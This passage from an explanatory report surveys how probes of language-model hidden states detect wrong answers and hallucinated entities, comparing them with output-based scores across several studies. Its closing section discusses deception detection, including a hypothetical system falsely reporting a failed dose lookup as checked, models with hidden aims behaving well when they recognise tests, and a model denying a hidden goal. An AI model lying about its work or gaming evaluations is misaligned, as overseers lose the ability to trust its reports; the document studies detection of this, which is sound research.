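A model's text shows only the tokens that the software picked, but the hidden states behind them may also reflect, for example, whether a name in the question was familiar. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, cite research that found directions in hidden states (weighted combinations of their numbers) that correspond to whether a model knows an entity and affect whether it answers or abstains.

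Training gives another reason to expect that what a model represents may differ from what it writes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) argues that truth is a useful feature for many tasks, so a model may learn to represent it. But a model that learns to imitate human text will learn to repeat common misconceptions. It could therefore represent a claim as false and still write it.

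The model computes its hidden states from the text, so they contain no secret information. Anyone with a copy of the model can run the prompt and answer through it again and get essentially the same vectors. These vectors give an assessor the result of the model's processing in a form that a simple classifier may be able to use.

### Building a linear probe

Suppose the pharmacy runs its own copy of a model. Its software team could build a probe in six steps:

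1. Collect the model's answers to, say, 2,000 questions about doses.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, using a trusted reference.
3. Choose a layer and one or more token positions, and save the hidden states found there.
4. If there are several positions, average their vectors, so that each answer has one vector $h$.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from $h$.
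6. Test it on questions that played no part in steps 3 to 5.

All answers to the same question should be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can do well on the test set by recognising questions from the training set.

The logistic regression gives each number in the vector a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

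Fitting means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. Each wrong answer adds $-\ln P(\text{wrong})$ to the loss, and each right answer adds $-\ln(1 - P(\text{wrong}))$. The software searches for the $w$ and $b$ that give the smallest total.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and fitting gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. The model answers "5 mg", with hidden states of (1.8, 0.4) for "5" and (1.0, 0.8) for "mg". Their average is (1.4, 0.6), so the total is $2(1.4) - 0.6 - 1 = 1.2$ and the estimated risk is 0.77. A second answer whose hidden states average (0.3, 1.1) has a total of −1.5 and an estimated risk of 0.18. If the first answer is wrong and the second is right, they add 0.26 and 0.20 to the loss.

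Averaging can dilute the signal. With the same weights, the number "5" alone would get a risk of 0.90 and "mg" only 0.55. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore compared single token positions. They used four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and found that probes worked best on the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are some of the AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia, on pronoun questions that test for gender bias (Winobias), and on mathematics:

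| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In practice, another language model has to find the exact answer within the text, which adds some computation.

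The best layer to probe usually lies between the middle and the end of the network. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) reports a median best layer of 25 out of 36 for Qwen3-8B and 57 out of 64 for Qwen3-32B when the probe reads the finished answer. The best layer depends on the model and the task, so the team should choose it on a separate validation set. Choosing it on the test questions would inflate the test score.

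### Other ways to use hidden states

SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, replaces the logistic regression with a small neural network but, like the linear probe, needs labels. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran true and false statements through OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b and trained the network on hidden states from one of five layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth to check that it hadn't just learned the topics.

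Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search does without them. It turns each yes–no question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". For each half of the pair, it subtracts the average hidden state of all statements with that answer, so that a probe can't simply detect the word "yes". It then trains a probe to give the two statements probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that minimise

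$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If $p^+$ is 0.9 and $p^-$ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Across 10 datasets, Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.2% for their probe, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. When they put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. This supports the idea that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give, although such prompts did not mislead most of the models they tested.

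The method has two weaknesses. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe on whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. The loss also isn't specific to truth, so any feature that reverses between the two statements can satisfy it. One such feature is what most people would say, and a probe that tracked it would fail on popular misconceptions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

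Semantic entropy probes (Jannik Kossen and colleagues, 2024) are trained to predict how much the meanings of sampled answers would vary. Training requires sampling answers to each training question, but not knowing which answers are right. After training, the model needs to run only once for each new question. According to Obeso and colleagues, these probes detect errors slightly less well than semantic entropy itself. Like semantic entropy, they also miss false answers that the model gives consistently.

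EigenScore, which Chao Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, does draw samples for each new question, but measures their spread in hidden states instead of grouping them by meaning. It takes one hidden state from each of $K$ answers, computes how these vary together, and averages the logarithms of the resulting eigenvalues, each of which measures the spread in one direction:

$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \lambda_i$$

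A small constant, such as 0.001, keeps every eigenvalue above zero. If all the answers have the same hidden state, every eigenvalue equals that constant and the score is at its minimum (−6.9 for a constant of 0.001), even if the answers are false.

*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires neither labels nor extra samples. It measures how widely the hidden states of an answer's tokens are spread within each layer, and how far those of the most important tokens move from layer to layer. Wrong answers tended to show less spread and less movement. On grade-school mathematics, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 across four models. For one of them, a DeepSeek-distilled Llama, simple token entropy had the same AUROC of 0.65.

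Mahalanobis distance addresses a different problem, which is whether an input resembles what the model has seen before. Kimin Lee and colleagues used it in 2018 to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. With $\mu$ as the average hidden state of familiar inputs and $\Sigma$ as their covariance, the distance is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

The formula measures distance relative to how much familiar inputs normally vary. Suppose the average hidden state is (0, 0) and the two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same ordinary distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. A large distance is a reason to check an answer, but a model can get an unfamiliar question right and a familiar one wrong. The full training data of a large language model are rarely available,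 so the pharmacy would have to use its own reference set.

All these methods need white-box access. They differ in what else they require:

| Method | Preparation | Computation for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SAPLMA | Labelled answers or statements | One run |
| Contrast-consistent search | Unlabelled pairs of statements | Two runs, one per statement |
| Semantic entropy probe | Several samples per training question | One run |
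| EigenScore | None | Several sampled answers |
| D2HScore | None | One run |
| Mahalanobis distance | Reference set of familiar inputs | One run |

### Invented names and dates in long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, by scoring every token of a long answer as the model writes it. For labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet find the entities in long answers and check each one through web search. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may lie in only some of them, such as the last digits of a year.

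They tried linear probes and a stronger version that also trains a small set of additional weights inside the model, known as LoRA adapters. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
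| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data did not include HealthBench or MATH. The probes' advantage over output-based scores was smaller on short answers. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy reached 0.94 on TriviaQA and the linear probe reached 0.92.

These scores are high, but the probes would still raise many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 10%, the LoRA probe caught 72% of invented entities in LongFact answers. If a long answer contains 100 entities and 10 are invented, the probe would flag about 7 of the invented ones and 9 of the 90 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider the probe's performance insufficient for high-stakes use.

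The labels are also sometimes wrong. When the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as unsupported. At those rates, it would mark about 8 of the 10 invented entities in the example and 14 of the genuine ones. The AUROCs measure how well the probes agree with such labels, so the probes could be better or worse at detecting actual errors than the scores in the table imply.

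Some false statements contain no invented entity. An answer might link a real judge to a real case that the judge never heard. Linear probes on whole claims, which Jiatong Han and colleagues (2025) used, are better suited to such errors. However, software has to separate the claims first, so it must wait until the model has finished a sentence.

### Does the model represent that it is wrong?

It is tempting to conclude from a successful probe that the model "knew" its answer was wrong. Several other explanations are possible.

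The probe may have learned the task by itself, because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and even a linear probe can use them to fit a few hundred arbitrary labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this effect. For the dose probe, the team could give each drug a random label, apply it to every answer about that drug, and train a second probe on these labels. They would then test both probes on new questions about the same drugs. If the real probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 and the control 0.85, the first result would be weak evidence that the probe detects correctness, because a probe could do almost as well by memorising drugs.

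A probe may also detect hard questions instead of wrong answers. In Orgad and colleagues' trivia results, a probe that read the end of the question, before the model had written any answer, scored 0.76, compared with 0.85 when it read the exact answer. Mrykhin and Malykh improved on a standard linear probe by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, their method, applied before the model answered, beat a linear probe that read the finished answer. Much of what these probes detect is therefore probably the model's chance of success on that kind of question.

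Surface features can mislead a probe too. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a linear probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, while a probe trained on both also worked on other topics. The first probe must have relied on something that accompanies truth only in affirmative sentences, perhaps how strongly the words are associated. "Paris" and "capital of France" are as strongly associated in the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France" as in the true one without "not". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) likewise concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which changing only the writing style reduced the accuracy of probes on a model with 27 billion weights to chance.

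The best evidence that the probe doesn't rely only on superficial cues comes from comparing answers to the same question, because the question's difficulty is the same for every answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be right. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. The hidden states must therefore contain some information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which the model doesn't fully use when choosing its output.

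The same study gives less reason to expect that probes can catch confident errors. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise how a model behaves over repeated samples. The probes identified questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Hidden states seem to show uncertainty more clearly than consistent errors.

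It is also unclear whose judgment a probe measures. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on text that another model had written, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Mrykhin and Malykh found that detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but that the largest model was usually the best detector of any model's errors. A good detector therefore doesn't need access to the process that produced the error. I think these results show at most that models often represent false answers differently from true ones when processing them. They don't show that a model noticed its error while writing, or that it meant to mislead. To show that a model uses this difference, researchers would have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change.

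### Using a probe on new questions

A probe fitted to dose questions is much less useful if it fails on questions about side effects. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but this is partly because they counted 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. A pharmacist using such a probe wouldn't know when to reverse its warnings. The probes also rarely did better than the lowest token score within the exact answer, which needs no training. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

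Other studies found similar failures. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe for Gemma 3 12B on two datasets and tested it on a third. Its AUROC was 0.55 on trivia, 0.51 on medical questions and 0.57 on grade-school mathematics. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues report that every method they analysed performed close to random on unfamiliar data. *DRIFT* (2026), by contrast, describes strong transfer among four datasets, with the layer fixed in advance so that the test data couldn't influence the choice. Obeso and colleagues' results on HealthBench and MATH, which their probes were not trained on, are also encouraging. The type of training data may matter. Their probes transferred well from long answers to short ones, but probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower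 on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

Besides making false statements, agents can call the wrong tool or give it the wrong arguments. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs of three small models and tested them on ordinary runs and on runs with three kinds of hostile interference. Token entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for every model in every condition, but most of these differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clear exception was one model in one condition, where the probe scored 0.43, worse than guessing, and token entropy scored 0.76.

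This result doesn't rule out better probes for tool use. The probes read the hidden state just before the model began to write the tool call, whereas token entropy was computed from the call itself. Bhandari and Lingthep had only 1,027 eligible training records across the three models, which is few for vectors of this size. But the probes trailed even on ordinary runs, so hostile conditions don't fully explain their weaker performance.

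One way to improve transfer is to remove information about the question. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, take the hidden states at the end of the question, $h_Q$, and at the end of the answer, $h_A$, and subtract the part of $h_A$ that points in the same direction as $h_Q$:

$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\|h_Q\|^2}\,h_Q$$

If $h_Q$ is (2, 0) and $h_A$ is (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). Yao and colleagues trained probes on three general question sets and tested them on biomedical questions from BioASQ. Across four models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.78, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for SAPLMA. Putting the question's hidden state back in improved the probe's performance on the kinds of questions it had trained on but worsened it on BioASQ. This fits the suspicion that ordinary probes rely partly on the question. The results come from one random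 seed and one new dataset, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A more direct remedy is to train on varied data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the type of truth they were trained on, but missed some kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. This shows that the types share a direction, even though the narrower probes didn't find it. A probe's failure on new data therefore doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information. But the combined training included examples of every type in the test, as did the corresponding run in *DRIFT*. The pharmacy can't assume the same success on a type of question it left out of training, and would need some labelled answers of that type, at least to test the probe.

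## Do internal signals find errors that outputs miss?

To use a probe, the pharmacy would need its own copy of the model and a set of checked answers. That effort is worthwhile only if the probe catches errors that output-based scores miss, or catches the same errors with less compute. Studies that test both methods on the same answers suggest that trained probes catch some additional errors, but fewer than their standalone AUROCs imply.

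### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets that cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, programming and tool use. Four models with 3 to 14 billion weights wrote the answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with reference answers. These are the average AUROCs over all the datasets:

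| Model | Black-box methods | Grey-box methods | White-box methods | Best output-based method | Best white-box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.75 (MIND) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 (perplexity) | 0.78 (SAPLMA) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 (P(True)) | 0.76 (SAPLMA) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 (P(True)) | 0.76 (MIND) |

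Averages over eight methods barely differ by access level, but an assessor would pick one good method. On every model, the best white-box method scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the best output-based one. Over the four models, the two best white-box methods, SAPLMA and MIND (a small neural network that reads the last layer), both averaged 0.75. The worst white-box method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 0.59, and the worst black-box method, verbalised confidence, averaged 0.61.

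SAPLMA's lead depended on the task. When models had to call software tools, SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93, while perplexity scored between 0.66 and 0.83. On summaries, no method scored above 0.70 for any of the four models. On programming problems with Llama 3.2 3B, P(True) scored higher than SAPLMA, at 0.77 compared with 0.73.

The comparison with output scores favours the probes because only the probes were trained. Li, Fang and colleagues fitted each probe to 60% of a dataset and tested it on another 20% of the same dataset, although probes usually do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. A probe can also learn the labeller's biases. If GPT-4o-mini tends to reject correct answers that include long explanations, the probe can learn to flag long explanations, and this will raise its test score because the test labels share the bias. Perplexity is not fitted to the labels, so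 it cannot learn their biases.

The sampling methods had only five samples per question, but that can't fully explain why semantic entropy averaged just 0.60. On mathematics it scored between 0.51 and 0.62, while a simple measure of word overlap between the same samples scored between 0.69 and 0.82. This version of semantic entropy weights each sample by the likelihood of its entire text, which may lower its scores. If the log-likelihoods of two 200-token solutions differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, their totals differ by 10 nats, and one solution gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other unless the software corrects for length. With weights that unequal, the entropy is close to zero even if the two solutions reach different answers.

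The weakest methods also look slightly better than they should. Several are close to guessing, which should give an AUROC below 0.5 about half the time, yet none of the AUROCs for individual datasets is below 0.5. This suggests that the evaluation reversed scores that gave an AUROC below 0.5, which a pharmacist couldn't do without knowing the right answers.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

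A high AUROC may also come from how a dataset presents its answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods with Llama 3.3 70B on six datasets, and a few of the methods on 11 more models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one.

Suppose a prompt contains a dosing question and two answers, the reference answer "20 mg once daily" and the wrong answer "40 mg twice daily". Software can distinguish them without any information about the drug. It converts each answer and the reference into vectors with one entry per word, then calculates the cosine of the angle between the answer's vector and the reference's. The correct answer is identical to the reference, so the cosine is 1. The wrong answer shares two of its four words with the reference, so the cosine is 2/(2 × 2), or 0.5, if all words have equal weight.

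Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that uses this kind of word matching and gives more weight to rarer words. Without access to the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of general questions for which ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers. Two white-box methods scored 1.00 on the same set. The baseline scored 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. A model that reads such a prompt computes its hidden states from the same words, so a probe can also pick up the match.

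Hussain and Kantarcioglu discount any method that scores within 0.05 of the baseline. A score that close is a sensible warning sign, although two detectors can have the same AUROC for different reasons. Their better evidence is a second run on HaluEval, in which the model answered the questions freely and the AUROC of their own probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Part of that fall may be because a model's own errors are harder to detect than the errors ChatGPT invented for the dataset.

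They classify the two remaining datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as freely generated. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and their own probe both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. Their probe, which they call DRIFT, uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. It is unrelated to the *DRIFT* study of transfer between datasets. Joining the four hidden states together worked just as well as using their differences.

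HaluBench's answers were probably not freely generated, however. The word-matching baseline needs a reference answer and a hallucinated one to compare, and it scored 0.77 on HaluBench. The sample also has exactly 250 right and 250 wrong answers, an unlikely result if 12 models had each answered in their own way. And a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, higher than the 0.64 it scored on HaluEval itself, so the two datasets may share cues. (A diagram in the paper puts the baseline near 0.50 on HaluBench, but the calculation of the probe's lead uses 0.77.)

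The probes' 0.88 should therefore be compared with 0.77, not with 0.5. The probes still lead by 0.11 on HaluBench. The lead nearly disappears on TruthfulQA, where SAPLMA averaged 0.71 over the 12 models and the new probe 0.67, against 0.69 for word matching.

RAGTruth contains answers that should be based on supplied documents, labelled by human experts. SAPLMA scored 0.46 on this dataset and the new probe 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their results table gives 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary over ten samples, and 0.39 for another method. If the 0.78 is correct, internal signals can detect errors in this dataset.

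### Why the same method gets different scores

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, but they disagree about several methods:

| Method | OpenHalDet | PARALLAX |
|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Training labels explain most of the disagreement. MIND was designed to work without labels, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on substitute labels derived from entropy. Li, Fang and colleagues instead used correctness labels, which mark answers right or wrong, to train both MIND and the semantic entropy probe, which originally learned to predict semantic entropy. Both methods did well with correctness labels and were close to guessing without them. P(True) and EigenScore need no training, and their scores hardly differ between the studies. The advantage of the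 white-box methods therefore seems to come from hidden states and correctness labels together.

Scores probably also depend on whether the model wrote the answers being checked. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on RAGTruth for the four main models, which had written their own answers to the questions. This is far above the 0.46 in PARALLAX, which used the original expert labels. Those labels predate Llama 3.3, so the probe was reading the model's hidden states as it processed text it hadn't written. This can't be the full explanation, because Obeso and colleagues' probes did almost as well on another model's text.

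There are two other likely causes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400 RAGTruth answers to train on, which is few for their own probe because it reads 49,164 numbers per answer. GPT-4o-mini's labels may also be easier to predict than the experts'. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same probe on the same answers, once with each set of labels.

### What hidden states add to a strong set of output signals

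If labels are so valuable, a fair test should also train the output-based detector on them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this in four steps:

1. Collect five groups of output signals: the answer chosen, its format, its text, the prompt, and a group that combines token probabilities with agreement among samples.
2. Train a logistic regression on each group to produce a risk score.
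3. Train another logistic regression to combine the five scores. This is the baseline.
4. Train a probe on the hidden states, add its score as a sixth input, and measure how much the AUROC improves.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue code. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains a code that doesn't exist, so a real code that doesn't match the description counts as right. In the second, the model answers multiple-choice questions.

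| Model and task | Output signals | Probe alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue codes | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, catalogue codes | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the hidden states added information. But the probe with the highest standalone AUROC (0.94) added the least.

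Out of every 10,000 pairs of one wrong answer and one right one, Qwen's probe orders 9,438 correctly. The output signals order 9,889 correctly, so even a perfect probe could fix only 111 more. Most of the pairs that Qwen's probe gets right are ones the output signals already get right. Adding the probe to the output signals leaves 95 pairs in the wrong order, a net improvement of 16.

The ceiling makes the gain look smaller than it is, since those 16 pairs are 14% of the ones the output signals misordered. On multiple-choice questions, the probe fixed 16% of Qwen's misordered pairs and 24% of Llama's. By this measure, Qwen's probe was almost as useful on the task with the tiny gain as on multiple-choice questions.

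The output baseline also had a shortcut on the catalogue task, because a classifier that has seen an invented code in training can recognise it when it appears again. The code Qwen wrote was enough alone to give an AUROC of 0.983. Li, Ma and Wang also ran a version that split the codes into blocks and tested on a block left out of training. The output baseline fell to 0.81, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.84. This version changed the labels and hidden states as well as the split, so its gain isn't directly comparable with the gain in the original version. The result is still consistent with hidden states adding more when a classifier can't memorise the answers.

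A weak baseline can make a probe look far more useful than it is. When Li, Ma and Wang removed token probabilities and agreement among samples from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.57. The gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.26, about nine times the original gain, but the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.83. Conversely, Llama's outputs often included explanations of its choices, and adding these to the baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

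These gains come from two small models and one subject. AUROC also doesn't show how many more errors the pharmacy would catch at its chosen threshold, which it would need to know before paying for white-box access.

### A shortcut in image captions

Another way to see what a detector relies on is to test it on models that describe images, because some of their errors come from word associations and others from misreading the image. A description may include a fork because the model has just generated the word "plate", or because it misidentified a spoon as a fork.

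In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 photographs. The detectors had to flag objects that the caption mentioned but the photograph didn't contain. Averaged over the models, the best white-box method had an AUROC of 0.81, while the two methods based on token probabilities scored 0.70 and 0.72.

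However, a score based only on an object's relative position in the caption reached 0.80. Models tend to invent objects late in a caption, perhaps because they infer them from objects they have already mentioned. On two older LLaVA models, this score beat all seven detectors. The white-box methods had a clearer advantage on some newer models. For Gemma 4, the best of them scored 0.80, compared with 0.73 for position.

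To test whether the detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues removed the sentences before an object and recalculated its risk score. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative ones, which restored the object's position but not the original content. Two of the methods use attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on other parts of its input. One adds up the attention to the image, and the other adds up the attention to earlier words in the caption. For one of the LLaVA models, position explained about 93% and 98% of the drop in these two methods' scores. Attention weights sum to 1, so a longer caption probably attracts more of the total and leaves less for the image. Position explained only about 20% of the drop for a method that compares the hidden states of the word and the image.

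The white-box methods outperformed token probabilities overall because they were better at detecting language-based errors. Chen and colleagues found no comparable advantage on errors that depend on the image. The methods most dependent on position hardly responded to the image, and they did little better than guessing when a different prompt made invented objects appear earlier in the caption. A high average can therefore hide poor performance on the task a user cares about, such as checking whether a scan shows what the report describes.

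Output signals were still useful alongside white-box methods. Adding token-probability methods to a group of white-box methods raised a related measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, by a relative 7.6%. In the cybersecurity study, hidden states were likewise useful even though the output signals were strong.

### What the detectors cost

A probe can be useful even when it adds little accuracy, if it replaces a slower method. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen's probe did slightly better alone than the full set of output signals, which required six answers to each question. Li, Fang and colleagues timed their detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with one graphics processor:

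| Method | Extra responses per question | Time for up to 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | 4.5 seconds |
| SAPLMA | none | 4.6 seconds |
| Verbalised confidence | one, very short | 10.9 seconds |
| P(True) | one, about 68 tokens | 174 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | five | 444 seconds |

Sampling took almost a hundred times as long as the single-run methods. P(True) was slow here only because the model wrote out an evaluation before its verdict, whereas the usual version needs a single token. The 5.1 seconds listed for SAR, a sampling method, probably leaves out the time needed to generate its samples, since it uses the same five samples as semantic entropy.

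The gap in processing time is wider for larger models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT's ten extra responses take about ten minutes of processor time per question with a 70-billion-parameter model. Once the hidden states were available, SAPLMA took 0.11 seconds and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe took 1.2 seconds.

These times leave out labelling answers, which may be the largest part of the work for a pharmacy. The timing runs used at most 100 answers per dataset, so SAPLMA had only about 60 for training. Its AUROC averaged 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the same four datasets in the main test. Perplexity, which needs no labels, scored 0.77 in the timing runs. These figures are very noisy because each dataset had only about 20 test answers, but a pharmacy with only a few dozen checked answers would probably do better starting with perplexity.

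### From small open models to frontier systems

None of the three text studies tested a model with more than 72 billion weights or one whose weights are private. Li, Fang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the Llama and Qwen models they chose. Their smaller set of results for Llama 3.3 70B gives some idea of what happens as models grow. Its verbalised confidence averaged 0.71 over seven datasets, compared with 0.68 for the 8-billion-weight Llama and 0.61 for the 3-billion-weight one.

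In Mbacke and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's stated confidence was already a good guide to its errors on science questions. If stated confidence keeps improving, probes of hidden states may add less on questions where the model can judge its own chances of being right. The probes' advantage had not clearly shrunk in the 70-billion-weight model, where the best probe averaged 0.80 on the seven datasets and the best output-based method 0.74, nearly the same gap as for the 8-billion-weight model.

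The kinds of error may also change. Stronger models may stop making uncertain guesses but keep some of their consistent errors, which Orgad and colleagues' probes detected poorly. If so, the remaining errors will be harder to detect with either probes or sampling.

Frontier systems also write long chains of reasoning and take many actions before they answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu included two reasoning models, and on HaluBench SAPLMA scored 0.79 with one and 0.87 with the other. But if HaluBench supplies the answers, those scores measure how well the probe judges prepared text, not how well it finds mistakes in the model's own reasoning.

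Developers could repeat the cybersecurity comparison on their own systems, since they have the hidden states, token probabilities and records of real use. A hospital that buys access to a system over the internet can measure only its outputs, so it would have to ask the developer how much a probe adds to those measurements and which questions the developer used to test the probe.

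## Can internal signals reveal deception or hidden aims?

A detector trained on right and wrong answers does not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose the pharmacy's system tries to look up a dose in a database and the lookup fails, but the system reports that it has checked the dose. It may have processed the error message as a successful lookup, which would be an honest mistake. Or it may represent the lookup as failed and report success anyway, which would be a lie. The pharmacist reads the same sentence in both cases, but clearer error messages would fix only the honest mistake.

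Output uncertainty is a poor guide to the difference. A model that always hides failed lookups would claim success in every sample, so its semantic entropy would be zero. Lying may still affect a model's token probabilities, and Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites research in which lying models spread their probability over more tokens. However, the deception probes that Kumar trained on four Gemma 3 models relied on something other than this token-level entropy. Their scores correlated with it at 0.45 at most, and removing its influence lowered their AUROC by at most 0.004.

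### The case for looking inside

A model with a hidden aim could pass every behavioural test by recognising the tests and behaving well in them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a common argument that only methods that read a model's internals can help with such a model. Unlike an honest model, a lying model presumably has to represent both the truth and the false statement, and a probe might detect that difference.

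In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked two models with different hidden goals about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so reading them wouldn't reveal which model was lying. A probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995.

### What counts as deception?

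Testing a deception detector requires examples with reliable labels, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't have enough of them. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Many apparent cases of it have a simpler explanation.

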